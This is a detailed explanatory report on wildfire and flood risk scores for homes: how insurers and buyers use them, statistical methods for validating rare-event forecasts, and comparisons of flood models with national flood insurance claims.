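An insurer can use a wildfire score to decide whether to accept a new customer, what to charge and whether to renew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is this the solution to California's soaring insurance prices* (2024), Allstate told California's regulator in 2019 that policies with CoreLogic scores above certain levels would be ineligible for renewal. Farmers used both FireLine and Z-FIRE to set limits for new and renewing customers. State Farm relied on another CoreLogic product when it decided not to renew 30,000 policies.

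Non-renewal can be expensive. United Policyholders, a consumer group, has republished the account of Mike Gregory of Walnut Creek, whose insurer, Mercury, dropped him in 2018 because of wildfire risk. He later learned that his FireLine score was 6, on a scale that runs to 30. The only replacement he could find was the state's FAIR Plan, plus a second policy to cover what that plan excludes. Together they cost about $6,100 a year, more than three times his old premium.

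Insurers can use the score, or the model behind it, to set prices for the customers they keep. Some companies sort homes into bands by score and charge more in the higher bands. State Farm multiplies its base rate by a location factor that it calculates from CoreLogic's and Verisk's catastrophe models. Michael Soller, a spokesman for California's insurance department, told the Los Angeles Times that a homeowner can pay double what someone else pays because of a risk score. The newspaper found effects this large only for a limited number of high-risk homes.

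A score's effect on premiums is fairly easy to separate from the effect of the fire risk itself. If the pricing formula includes the score, owners of two otherwise identical houses with different scores will pay different premiums, whether or not one house is more likely to burn.

*How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) used such formulas to reconstruct six large California insurers' 2021 premiums for 100,000 houses in zip codes with high wildfire risk. The five companies that operate statewide each charged close to $2,400 a year on average. But the highest and lowest premiums for the same house differed by an average of almost $1,500. One reason for such gaps is that insurers use different risk measures.

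The insurers' information ranged from coarse to fine:

| Insurer | How it measured wildfire risk in 2021 |
|---|---|
| AAA of Southern California, Liberty Mutual | Factors set by zip code |
| USAA | Zip code factors based on catastrophe models |
| Allstate, Nationwide | Bands of CoreLogic's wildfire score |
| State Farm | Catastrophe model results for each square kilometre |

Boomhower and colleagues calculate that each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss should add about $1.18 to a premium. The additional 18 cents pays for the capital an insurer must hold against a catastrophic year. State Farm's premiums rose by close to $1.18 per extra dollar of expected loss, USAA's by $2.17 and Liberty Mutual's by $2.46. Allstate and Nationwide also charged far more than the calculated rate in their riskier bands, and generally refused new customers with CoreLogic scores above 30 on a scale of 5 to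 100.

The researchers' main explanation is the winner's curse. In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value. In insurance, the company that wins a customer is often the one that underestimated the risk. Suppose two houses have the same score, but their expected wildfire losses are $100 and $500 a year. An insurer that knows only the score charges each of them $300 for wildfire. A competitor with a finer model charges $100 and $500. The competitor wins the safer house, and the first insurer gets the riskier one, on which it expects to lose $200 a year. To avoid this, the first insurer has to raise its price for both houses or stop covering houses with that score.

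In a simulation where Allstate competed with State Farm and every household chose the cheapest policy, the homes Allstate won had expected losses about 50% higher than the homes it lost. When the researchers assumed that switching insurers costs a household the equivalent of $500, the homes won by the less informed insurers had expected losses only 5% to 10% higher than the homes they lost. Few Californians switch insurers, so the smaller figures are probably closer to the truth.

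Calling State Farm better informed is somewhat circular. The study measures risk with CoreLogic's average annual loss, and State Farm uses CoreLogic's model, so its prices were always likely to follow that measure closely. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with US Forest Service data, although State Farm's prices were then below expected losses. The study shows fairly well that insurers with coarser measures charge more in high-risk areas or avoid them, but it doesn't show that the finer model is right about individual houses.

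These results describe the market in 2021, when California let insurers use catastrophe models to divide costs among customers but not to justify a higher overall rate. The state has since begun allowing insurers to use complex models when setting prices, according to NBC Bay Area's *California moves to create public wildfire algorithm to ease insurance crisis* (2025), so errors in the models may now affect more people's premiums.

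### Mortgage lenders

Scores affect lending most clearly through insurance. Most lenders require home insurance, so a house that loses its cover because of a wildfire score can also be hard to finance. If a borrower's policy lapses, the lender buys one on the borrower's behalf. Boomhower and colleagues note that these policies usually cost more and protect only the lender's interest.

There is much less evidence that lenders use scores to approve or price individual loans. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues note that many banks use CoreLogic's estimates, and Fairweather and colleagues mention that First Street was selling its forecasts to the government-sponsored enterprises, which include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of US mortgages. But a bank could use such data only to estimate the risk in its whole portfolio, and neither paper documents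 a lender that refused a loan or raised an interest rate because of a score.

Research on buyers gives some hints about lending. In the Redfin experiment, prices changed, but the researchers detected no change in the size of buyers' mortgages. Billings and colleagues found that people who bought homes labelled "extreme" were more likely to use loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. If the labels are right, some flood risk is moving towards a public insurer.

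### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Suppose the house by the creek from the first section would sell for $400,000. If a mistaken "extreme" label lowers the price by 3.3%, the owner loses $13,200. Suppose instead that the score is far too low and a buyer who trusts it goes without flood insurance. Over a 30-year mortgage, the buyer has a 26% chance of at least one flood that does $50,000 or more of damage. The buyer's average loss over those years is $19,500, not very different from the seller's. But most such buyers will lose nothing, and a few will lose far more than they can afford.

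Sellers whose homes have risk scores that are too high are also easier to identify than buyers whose homes have scores that are too low. The sellers can see the score and may be able to point to a lost sale, while the buyers may not learn of the mistake until the home floods. Most complaints are therefore likely to be about scores that are too high, even if scores are too low just as often.

Part of the harm from either error is that money moves between buyer and seller. A buyer who isn't put off by a mistaken "extreme" label gets a bargain, and the seller of a home whose risk is underrated is paid too much. The Environmental Defense Fund's *US Housing Market Overvalued by $200 Billion Due to Unpriced Climate Risks* reports a study, co-written by First Street researchers, which estimated that homes in flood zones were overpriced by $121 billion to $237 billion and that low-income households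 were especially vulnerable to a correction. But correcting prices doesn't necessarily protect poorer households. Billings and colleagues found that buyers of homes labelled "extreme" had incomes 5.3% lower, mainly because the labels had made those homes cheaper.

Understated risk also leads to damage that people could have avoided. Lee (2021), in *Adaptation to Natural Disasters by Better Information*, studied laws that require sellers to disclose flood risk. The laws lowered home prices in high-risk areas by 4% and reduced damage per person from small and moderate floods by at least 6%. Lee studied seller disclosures, not private scores, but the results suggest that warning buyers reduces damage as well as changing who bears the loss.

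A homeowner whose risk score is too high pays more for insurance or loses cover, while the insurer bears the cost of scores that are too low. Competition makes underestimates more dangerous to the insurer, because it is most likely to win the homes it has scored too low. An insurer that knows this will add a margin to premiums in high-risk areas, so it may overcharge owners there even if its scores are right on average.

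Matthew Kahn, one of the economists behind the Redfin experiment, believes buyers should see the data even if it isn't perfectly accurate. USC Dornsife quotes him as saying that better-informed buyers give sellers an incentive to protect their homes. That argument is weaker where the score doesn't account for the protection. First Street's flood score, for example, doesn't account for a raised floor, so an owner who raised a house would have to persuade buyers of the improvement some other way.

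## How can a forecast of a rare disaster at one address be tested?

People act on a house's risk score long before anyone can know whether it was right, and watching the house seldom settles the question. Suppose one provider gives a house a 1% annual chance of flooding and another gives it 2%. Thirty years without a flood have a 74% probability under the lower rating and 55% under the higher one. That record favours the lower rating by about 4 to 3, which is very weak evidence. A flood next year would, by itself, favour the higher rating by only 2 to 1.

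*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains that this difficulty is fundamental because nobody can measure the probability of an event that happens only once. The paper's example is rain, but the argument also applies to houses. Nobody could tell from outcomes alone whether every house has a 1% chance of flooding this year or whether it is already determined which 1% will flood. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves a related result, that no test on a finite set of data can establish that an ordinary forecasting model is right about each individual.

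An auditor can refute a model if a large group of homes floods far more or less often than the provider forecast. But even if the group's average forecast is right, the model may be wrong about many of the homes, because overestimates for some can cancel underestimates for others.

A hypothetical district has 1,000 homes. Of these, 200 are in a hollow and flood at a rate of 4.2% a year, while the other 800 are on higher ground and flood at 0.2%. The rate for the whole district is 1%. A provider that ignores elevation and rates every home at 1% will be right about the district as a whole, but an auditor who checks the hollow separately will find about four times as many floods there as the provider forecast.

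*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a series of increasingly strict checks of this kind. The weakest compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. The strictest makes the same comparison within every subset that an auditor could pick out using the forecaster's information. By that standard, the provider has made no error if it had no data on ground height. Two providers with different information can therefore give the same home different chances without either making a mistake. Dawid advises using the more detailed information where it exists, which for an owner in the hollow means using the higher figure.

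### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes the usual check, a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins and plots the average forecast in each bin against how often the event happened. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

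The number of bins can change the diagram drastically, as the researchers found when they sorted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically, assuming that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Ten bins of equal width would be nearly useless for home scores, because a house with a 0.1% annual chance and one with a 9% chance would both fall in the lowest bin.

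Discrimination is a score's ability to rank properties that suffer losses above those that do not. To measure it for flood scores, an analyst picks a cut-off and calculates the share of flooded homes and the share of dry homes that scored above it. Repeating this for every cut-off and plotting one share against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen flooded home had a higher score than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank homes no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every flooded home scored above every dry one.

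A model can rank homes well and still get every probability wrong. In this invented example, Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B doubles all of A's forecasts.

| Group of 10,000 homes | Homes that flooded this year | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Highest risk | 500 | 5% | 10% |
| **AUC** | | **0.77** | **0.77** |
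| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | **0.0195** | **0.0203** |

The AUC is the same because it depends only on the order of the scores (Gneiting and Walz, 2019, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical prediction, says that AUC "entirely disregards calibration". A company selling Model B could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.77 while its customers charged twice the expected loss.

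This doesn't matter to an insurer that only wants to identify its riskiest tenth of homes, because it only needs the homes ranked well. AUC can also be calculated for a 1-to-10 score with no stated probability. But a high national AUC may only mean that the model ranks the Gulf coast above the Nevada desert. A buyer choosing between two houses on the same street needs to know how well the model ranks neighbouring homes.

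The Brier score covers both qualities. For each home, the analyst takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none), squares it, and then averages over all homes. A forecaster does best, on average, by giving an honest estimate, according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013)). Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score into parts:

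**Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty**

Uncertainty is the score from giving every home the overall frequency. In the example, that frequency is about 2% and the score is 0.0199. Discrimination improves both models' scores by 0.00045 relative to that, but miscalibration worsens Model B's by 0.00087, so Model B scores worse than a forecast that gives all 30,000 homes the same probability.

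The example also shows why a Brier score means little on its own. For rare events even a poor model scores close to zero, so a provider that quotes a score of 0.02 should also give the score that results from forecasting the overall frequency for every home.

### Comparing models without opening them

Actuaries have their own versions of these tests, which suit proprietary models because the analyst doesn't need to know how a model works. *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Casualty Actuarial Society, 2021) states that the analyst needs only past outcomes and each model's prediction for each policy.

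In a simple lift chart, the analyst sorts policies by predicted loss, divides them into perhaps ten equal groups, and plots the average predicted and actual losses for each group. Actual losses should be close to predicted losses, rise from group to group, and differ widely between the lowest and highest groups. In the monograph's example, actual losses under an insurer's current plan ranged from 55% of the average in the lowest group to 130% in the highest. Under a new model they ranged from 40% to 160%, so the new model was better at separating low-risk policies from high-risk ones.

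A double lift chart compares two models. For each home, the analyst divides one model's predicted loss by the other's, then sorts the homes by that ratio and groups them. The models disagree most about the homes in the groups at either end, and the better model is the one whose predictions are closer to actual losses there. In the monograph's version, the analyst first divides each model's predictions by that model's average prediction. The chart therefore doesn't show an error that doubles every prediction, so the analyst has to check the totals separately.

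Roth and colleagues provide the theory for this kind of contest. If two models disagree substantially about many homes, an analyst can find a large group of homes for which their average forecasts differ. The observed frequency of disasters in that group must contradict at least one of the models. The analyst can then correct that model for the group and repeat the process until the models nearly agree. The researchers stress that this method guarantees agreement, but the models may agree well before they are accurate. The method also requires enough independent cases, and disasters provide very few.

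### How many homes, and for how long?

An auditor suspects that homes rated at 1% a year really flood at 2%. The auditor will accept a 5% chance of rejecting a correct rating and wants an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists. A standard approximation gives the number of house-years needed, where a house-year is one house observed for one year:

**n = (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 800**

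In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In 800 house-years the auditor should see about 8 floods if the rating is right and 16 if the true chance is 2%. The auditor would reject the rating at 13 or more. Telling 0.2% from 0.4% takes about 4,000 house-years because the floods are rarer. The same formula gives only about 75 house-years for telling 1% from 5%, since the error is larger.

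Eight hundred homes watched for one year sounds easy, but the formula assumes that they flood independently. Neighbouring homes don't. Suppose 1,000 homes stand in one valley and the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, which means that when one home floods, each of the others has about a 50% chance of flooding too. The usual correction for clustered data gives the number of independent observations they are worth in a year:

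**1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 2**

At two independent observations a year, the auditor needs about 400 years of data. Adding homes in the same valley doesn't help, because even 10,000 of them would provide only about as much information as two independent homes. Even if the correlation between homes were only 0.01, 1,000 homes would be equivalent to 91 independent ones.

Adding valleys makes the test much shorter. If 200 such valleys flooded independently, they would supply 400 observations a year and the test would take two years. But one hurricane or wet winter can flood many valleys, so the test would take longer. An auditor should therefore count storms and river basins as well as homes, and should distrust narrow error margins on a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the error bands on their own diagrams assume independent, or at least interchangeable, cases.

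### "It has never flooded"

Owners often object that a house with a high score has never flooded. How much this proves depends on the chance that the provider forecast:

| Forecast annual chance | Probability of 40 dry years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | About one in a trillion |

Forty years without a flood do not refute a 1% annual rating, since two-thirds of correctly rated homes would have the same record. They are very strong evidence against a 50% rating. Moneywise reported that California's largest listing service complained about ratings that high in neighbourhoods with no floods for 40 to 50 years. A single house can therefore refute a forecast if the forecast is high enough. Forty dry years have less than a 5% probability only when the annual chance of flooding is above about 7%.

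People who complain are not a random sample, which matters for the middle of the table. Among 1,000 unrelated homes with a true 10% annual chance of flooding, about 15 would stay dry for 40 years by luck, and their owners would be the most likely to object. If the annual chance were 50%, luck wouldn't produce even one such home in the country.

The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded every flood. First Street's flood score counts an inch of water reaching the building, which may cause no damage and lead to no insurance claim. If only one such flood in ten is recorded, a home with a 50% annual chance of flooding has a 5% annual chance of a recorded flood, and the probability of 40 years without one is 13%, not one in a trillion. But the home would have flooded about 20 times in those 40 years, and long-standing residents would probably remember some of the floods.

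The rating also estimates the current chance of a flood, which may be higher than it was for most of the record because of new buildings upstream, a failing drain or heavier rain. If the annual chance averaged 10% over the 40 years, the probability of a dry record would be 1.5%, which is low but not implausible. Before rejecting a high rating, an auditor should ask which floods the record would have captured and what has changed since.

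### Claims, past events and other models

Insurance claims are the most direct test of a loss estimate, because a claim depends on everything from the rainfall to the repair bill. For the same reason, an error in one part of the estimate can offset an error in another. A model that puts the annual chance of a flood at 2% and the damage at $25,000 gives an average annual loss of $500, and so does one that puts them at 1% and $50,000. Both could match the claims total, so the match would not show which model is right about the chance of a flood.

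Old claims also need adjusting before anyone can compare them with a current model. Dusseau and colleagues compared several flood models with federal claims, scaling up past losses for inflation and for growth in the number of insured homes. They could not adjust for flood defences built since, and they caution that the historical record is a single sample that may not represent the long-term average. Their flood counts included claims that the insurer denied because the damage was below the deductible, but not floods for which the owner never filed a claim.

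Insured homes are also unrepresentative. Dusseau and colleagues note that 57% of federal residential policies cover homes in FEMA's high-risk zones, which contain only 4% of properties. A match between national totals is weak evidence of accuracy in smaller areas, because models with similar totals can differ widely by zip code.

A hindcast tests an earlier step in the modelling. The modeller runs the model for a past storm or fire, using the weather of the time, and compares the result with the area that flooded or burned. This can show whether the model puts the flooding or fire in the right places, but not how often such an event will happen. A model could reproduce a flood accurately and still treat a 100-year storm as a 50-year one, doubling the estimated yearly probability of that flood for every house in its path. Modellers also tend to choose well-documented disasters, which they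 may already have used to adjust the model.

Comparing models with one another requires no waiting and can cover every home. *Making climate risk data open* (Chegwidden, Allen and colleagues, 2026) relies on such comparisons for CarbonPlan's wildfire model, on the grounds that there is "no ground truth" in estimating risk. That is right about individual buildings but too pessimistic about large groups. The team also checked its model against past fires and found that land that had burned had a higher modelled burn probability, on average, than land that had not. This supports the model's ranking of places but doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate, because burned land would still have had the higher average if every probability were doubled.

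Two models may agree because they share data. Chegwidden and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds on a US Forest Service project and shares inputs with it, so a close match between the two is weaker support than a match between unrelated models. Disagreement is more informative, because two models that forecast different average risks for the same group of homes can't both be right. This holds only if both models forecast the same thing, and wildfire scores from different providers often don't.

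Providers often point to peer review as well. First Street describes its models as both peer-reviewed and "validated repeatedly against real-world events", and Zillow stressed the peer review when it introduced the scores, according to *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (Garza, 2025). These are separate claims. Peer reviewers judge whether the method is sound and whether the reported tests support the conclusions. They don't normally examine the scores of individual homes, and they can't know what will happen to those homes later. A published paper may include good validation, such as the 2020 flood paper's comparison of its river flows with government estimates. But First Street has since changed its simulation program, so a review of the 2020 method is weak evidence about the scores buyers see now.

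### Testing a learned model on events it has seen

Developers can test a machine-learning model more easily than a simulation, because they can train it on some past events and see how well it predicts others. But if information about the test events gets into the training data, which statisticians call data leakage, the model will look more accurate than it is.

Developers commonly set aside a random 30% or 40% of the records to test the model. The Casualty Actuarial Society warns in a monograph that this is not enough when one event affects many policyholders. A single windstorm damages many homes in the same area, so a random split puts some of its losses in the training data and others in the test data. The test results will then be too optimistic, because the model was trained on losses from the same storm. The society recommends taking the test data from different years than the training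 data.

Randomly splitting houses into training and test sets can make a wildfire model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a fire driven by an east wind destroys most of the houses on one side of a canyon, and a developer trains a model on 70% of the canyon's houses and tests it on the rest. The model can learn that houses at a certain elevation, facing a certain way, burned down, and will then predict the remaining losses almost perfectly. Those patterns may be useless in another canyon where the wind blows from a different direction, so a fair test would leave the whole fire out of the training data.

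Leakage can also happen in ways that are harder to spot. An analyst may use all the data to decide which variables to include, and only then set some aside for testing. A developer may try dozens of versions on the same test data and keep the best, which in effect uses the test data for training. If the model uses aerial photographs, some may date from after the fire and show an empty lot where a house stood.

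The Casualty Actuarial Society advises developers to rebuild the chosen model on all the data once testing is over, so that its estimates are as reliable as possible. A developer who follows this advice sells a version trained on every event in its records, and an auditor who tests that version on the same events will overestimate its accuracy. For a fair test, the auditor must either get an older version trained only on data up to a known date or wait for new fires.

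### What can anyone check about a 30-year forecast?

Waiting to see which homes flood is a poor way to test First Street's flood scores, because they cover a 30-year period. Nobody will know the full outcome of the 2020 scores until about 2050, and the company has already replaced the model that produced them.

An auditor can check a forecast's early years, but these contain little information about the trend. Consider 1,000 homes that flood independently, each with a 1% chance this year. One provider expects the chance to stay the same, while another expects it to rise steadily to 2% in the thirtieth year. Over 30 years, the first provider expects 300 floods and the second expects 450. Over the first five years, they expect 50 and 53, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 7 in either direction. Five years of data could therefore show that both providers had the present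 risk badly wrong, but not which of them was right about the future.

A modeller could instead use only data from before 1990 to forecast the next 30 years, then compare the forecast with what happened. This tests the method for projecting a trend, but only on the warming that has already occurred, and the modeller already knows how those years turned out and may have built the model accordingly. A forecast of the future also depends on an emissions scenario. If emissions follow a different path, a provider could model floods correctly and still be wrong about how many homes flood.

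## Do flood scores match insurance claims and past floods?

The NFIP has published decades of claims, so researchers can check flood models against real losses without waiting 30 years. Several models' national averages are close to those in the claims. First Street's loss estimates look too high in the widest comparison, though by how much is uncertain. None of the main published tests took homes with known Flood Factors and counted how many flooded, so these tests are weak evidence about whether a score of 9 on a particular listing is right.

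### Seven models and 47 years of claims

Dusseau and colleagues published the widest comparison in February 2026. Its estimates for Verisk, KatRisk and Moody's RMS come from documents that FEMA released when buying reinsurance for the NFIP. Those for Aon, Karen Clark & Company and the Florida Public Flood Loss Model come from submissions to Florida's model reviewers. First Street's come from its own 2020 and 2021 reports.

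The journal has since attached a note to the paper. The researchers reported errors in their data and methods, and a major correction is under review. The note doesn't identify the errors, so all of the paper's figures are provisional.

The models cover different sets of homes, so comparing their total losses would be useless. Dusseau and colleagues compared burn rates instead. To get one from the claims, they took the NFIP's payments for 1978–2024 and scaled each year's losses to 2022 conditions:

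**Trend factor = (policies in 2022 ÷ policies that year) × (consumer prices in 2022 ÷ that year) × (home prices in 2022 ÷ that year)**

Suppose 2022 had twice as many policies as some earlier year, consumer prices twice as high and home prices three times as high. The formula multiplies these increases together, so a $1 million loss from the earlier year would count as $12 million. But if the home prices aren't adjusted for inflation, they already include it, and the formula counts it twice. The loss should count as $6 million.

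The scaled losses average $2.27 billion a year on $1,306 billion of coverage, a burn rate of $1.74. The average for the three models that the paper links to NFIP pricing (Verisk, KatRisk and RMS) is $1.80, less than 4% higher. But that figure leaves out the models' worst years:

| Burn rate | Losses up to the 150-year level | All simulated losses |
|---|---|---|
| KatRisk | $1.50 | $2.31 |
| Verisk | $1.80 | $2.75 |
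| Average, with RMS for coastal floods | $1.80 | $2.63 |

The researchers used the cut-off because a catastrophe model includes years far worse than any in a 47-year record, so its full average should be higher than the record's. They fitted a curve to the NFIP's annual losses, estimated that the worst year had a return period of 152 years, and excluded simulated losses beyond about that level. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the two averages fully comparable, because the worst year has a weight of 1 in 47 in the claims average and a 152-year loss should have a weight of about 1 in 152.

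The match also depends on the years of claims used, because losses were fairly stable before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Claims for 2000–2024 alone give a burn rate of $2.37, which is 32% above the models' capped average and 10% below their full average.

Dusseau and colleagues note that the NFIP's average loss is well within one standard deviation of the models' averages. This test is very easy to pass because the standard deviation of annual losses is about $5.4 billion, so the range runs from below zero to more than $8 billion. The uncertainty in a 47-year average is a more useful figure. If the years are independent, it is $5.4 billion divided by the square root of 47, or about $0.8 billion, roughly a third of the average. The record is therefore too noisy to reliably distinguish a burn rate of $1.80 from one of $2.63, and a match within 4% is partly luck.

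The match would also be less impressive if the modellers had used the same claims to build their models. Dusseau and colleagues don't say whether Verisk, KatRisk or Moody's did. At least one probably did, since the NFIP's claims records are public. *New insights into US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance big data* analysed more than two million of them. A model fitted to past claims should reproduce their average, whether or not it can predict new ones. A fairer test would use only claims from after the models were finished. The model figures are based on NFIP policies from May 2022, so the study's record contains less than three years of such claims.

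In Florida, four of the five models have burn rates between $1.81 and $2.75 per $1,000 of coverage. Karen Clark & Company's is $0.17, about one-thirteenth of Verisk's. On $250,000 of coverage, the expected loss is about $43 a year instead of $565. Dusseau and colleagues point to the company's damage functions, which level off at 57% of a building's value in 15 feet of inland floodwater, compared with 72% and 74% in two other models. That difference is much too small to explain a 13-fold gap, although the curves may differ more in shallow water. The company also estimates storm surge by spreading a peak water level over the land, without simulating how the water moves.

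The Florida models' results match much less closely for individual zip codes. Of the three models with published zip code figures, the two most similar, Aon's and the Florida Public Flood Loss Model, had an r-squared of 0.47, meaning that one model's results accounted for less than half of the variation in the other's.

### Are First Street's losses too high?

In their paper's summary, Dusseau and colleagues report that First Street's flood damage estimates are roughly twice those of other models. They could not compare First Street's burn rate with historical losses, so they compared its loss estimates with other models' and only its count of flooded properties with insurance claims.

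To estimate the share of properties that flood in an average year, the researchers drew a curve through First Street's published totals for the 5-year, 100-year and 500-year floods. The result was 1.09%. The NFIP's rate of flooded properties, scaled to 2022, is 0.79%, so First Street's estimate is 1.38 times as high. The researchers think the real excess is larger, because most NFIP policies cover homes in FEMA's high-risk zones and most homes in First Street's data are outside them.

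But without the scaling, the NFIP's rate is 1.18%, slightly above First Street's. The argument about riskier insured homes would still apply, though. First Street may also count shallow flooding that never leads to a claim.

For losses, Dusseau and colleagues limited the comparison to homes in FEMA's high-risk zones. First Street's burn rate there was $11.69, and the average for the other three models was $7.82, which makes First Street's 1.5 times as high. The estimates still differ in what they include. The paper's supplement, *Validation of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (2026), lists five differences:

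| Difference | Effect on First Street's burn rate, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| First Street's losses are ground-up, the full cost of the damage. The others' are gross, after deductibles and similar reductions. | Raises it |
| The other models subtract depreciation. First Street may not. | Raises it |
| The other models include demand surge, the rise in repair costs after a disaster. First Street's apparently don't. | Lowers it |
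| The other models include contents and commercial buildings. | Lowers it |
| The study assumes $250,000 of coverage for every First Street home, more than the average building is worth in nearly every state. | Lowers it |

The researchers could not measure any of these effects, and they think the most important are the coverage assumption and the two that raise First Street's figure. Their "high confidence" in an overestimate is therefore hard to justify from this list alone. However, their calculation also strongly favours First Street, because they divided the other models' losses on all NFIP policies by the coverage of homes in the high-risk zones, which is only a third of the total. This inflates the $7.82, so the true gap could be wider than 1.5.

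The doubling comes from other published results for KatRisk's model. For single-family homes in New Jersey, New York and North Carolina, First Street's expected losses total $1,459 million a year and KatRisk's total $707 million. Some of these numbers appear to be wrong. For North Carolina, KatRisk's figures are 290,542 properties at an average of $1,211, or $352 million, but the paper gives a total of $172 million. New York's total doesn't match its property count and average either. If the counts and averages are right and the totals are wrong, First Street's losses across the three states are about 1.5 times KatRisk's instead of 2 times. A national comparison shows a larger gap, with $20.3 billion for First Street and $7.1 billion for KatRisk.

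First Street's excess is also concentrated in a few states, and its burn rate was higher than the other models' in only 17 of the lower 48. Its highest burn rates were $46.80 in Delaware and $44.01 in South Carolina, and the researchers could not explain either. Its estimates tended to be higher than the other models' in coastal states and lower in inland ones.

The Nebraska Attorney General's lawsuit relies heavily on the paper. The complaint wrongly presents the doubling as a comparison with claims and doesn't mention the journal's note about errors. Nebraska is also an inland state, and the paper's general pattern would suggest that First Street's loss estimates there are lower than other models'.

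The complaint alleges that First Street has not publicly responded to the paper. It also describes how Matthew Eby, the company's founder and chief executive, responded to an earlier study of Los Angeles that found little agreement between First Street's model and another about which properties were at risk. Eby argued that the best way to validate a model is to check it against real floods, including FEMA's damage claims. Outsiders can do this only with averages unless First Street shares its data. CarbonPlan asked providers for sample data for an independent comparison, but First Street and Verisk declined.

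Dusseau and colleagues believe First Street's newer estimates are also too high. In 2024 the company estimated average annual flood losses at $61.5 billion, more than three times its 2021 figure, although the new total includes commercial buildings and inflation. The increase is a reason for suspicion, but the researchers did not test the 2024 model, and First Street has since replaced its flood simulation.

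### The validation by First Street's partners

First Street developed its original flood model with academics and Fathom, a British flood modelling company. Members of that team have published two sets of tests.

In their paper on the original model, Bates and colleagues compared flood maps using the critical success index (CSI), which is the area both maps show as wet divided by the area at least one shows as wet. A perfect match scores 1. The index excludes land that both maps show as dry, because counting it would make almost any model look good.

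The model's CSI was 0.78 against FEMA's 100-year zones. For every 100 map squares in those zones, the model predicted flooding in 85 and missed 15. It also predicted flooding in 8 or 9 squares outside them. Against more detailed local models in Iowa, it scored 0.87 for the 100-year flood and 0.69 for the 5-year flood. These are strong results for a national model, since good local models typically score 0.7 to 0.8 against satellite images and other observations. But the benchmarks are also models, and the 30-metre squares are too coarse to test whether the model can distinguish a house's flood risk from its neighbour's.

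The FEMA comparison also leaves out the most disputed part of the score, flooding from rain that collects before it reaches a river, because FEMA's zones omit it. The team therefore ignored land outside those zones that only the rainfall part of the model showed as flooded. This was fair, since land missing from FEMA's map can still flood, but it meant the test could not detect even a large overestimate of rainfall flooding.

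Bates and colleagues used insurance claims to check the model's estimates of frequent floods. In about one year in five, at least 1.76% of National Flood Insurance Program policies have a claim, and the model places 1.70% of US buildings within the 5-year flood area. The previous version placed 3.33% there, so the new one is probably more realistic. But the share of policies with claims and the share of buildings in the flood area would be equivalent only if the 5-year flood struck everywhere in the same year. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that claims come from a mixture of frequent and rare floods.

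Wing, Lehman and colleagues (2022) tested a flood model's estimates of losses as well as flooding in *Inequitable patterns of US flood risk in the Anthropocene*. Insured homes are more likely than other homes to be in high-risk zones, so they weighted the model's results to match the insured homes' mix of risk zones.

| National average | NFIP records | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage to buildings that ever flood, as a share of their value | 0.342% | 0.340% |
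| Share of buildings flooded each year | 1.18% | 1.33% |
| Yearly damage to all buildings, as a share of their value | 0.082% | 0.080% |

The two damage figures match more closely than the $1.80 and $1.74 in Dusseau and colleagues' paper, but the model's share of flooded buildings is about 13% higher than the NFIP's. These results are consistent with Dusseau and colleagues' doubts about First Street, which estimated losses from Fathom's flood depths but used different building data and damage functions. Fathom's losses could therefore be right even if First Street's were too high.

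The benchmark also depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. Wing and colleagues' 0.082%, or $0.82 per $1,000, is less than half the $1.74 that Dusseau and colleagues calculated from the same programme's claims. One reason is that Wing and colleagues divided losses by the full replacement value of insured homes, while Dusseau and colleagues divided them by the amount of coverage, which the NFIP caps at $250,000 for a house.

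The count of flooded properties has a similar problem. In Wing and colleagues' model, 2.26% of buildings inside FEMA's zones and 0.12% of those outside flood each year. About 4% of US properties are in the zones, so the national rate would be roughly 0.2%. That is about a fifth of the 1.09% that Dusseau and colleagues derived from First Street's report. The two models share much of their flood simulation, so the difference probably comes from how the papers define "flooded". Until someone settles which definition corresponds to a claim, the figure of 1.38 is weak evidence of an overestimate.

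Wing and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes flood frequency and buildings' vulnerability have not changed since 1968, and that they filled in missing replacement values for 10–15% of the policy records. They estimate annual US flood losses at about $32 billion. The range is $30.5 billion to $33.8 billion if the model's errors are shared within each river catchment but not between them, and $4.6 billion to $96.8 billion if every error runs in the same direction nationwide. They consider the second assumption physically implausible, but they found little objective guidance for choosing between the assumptions.

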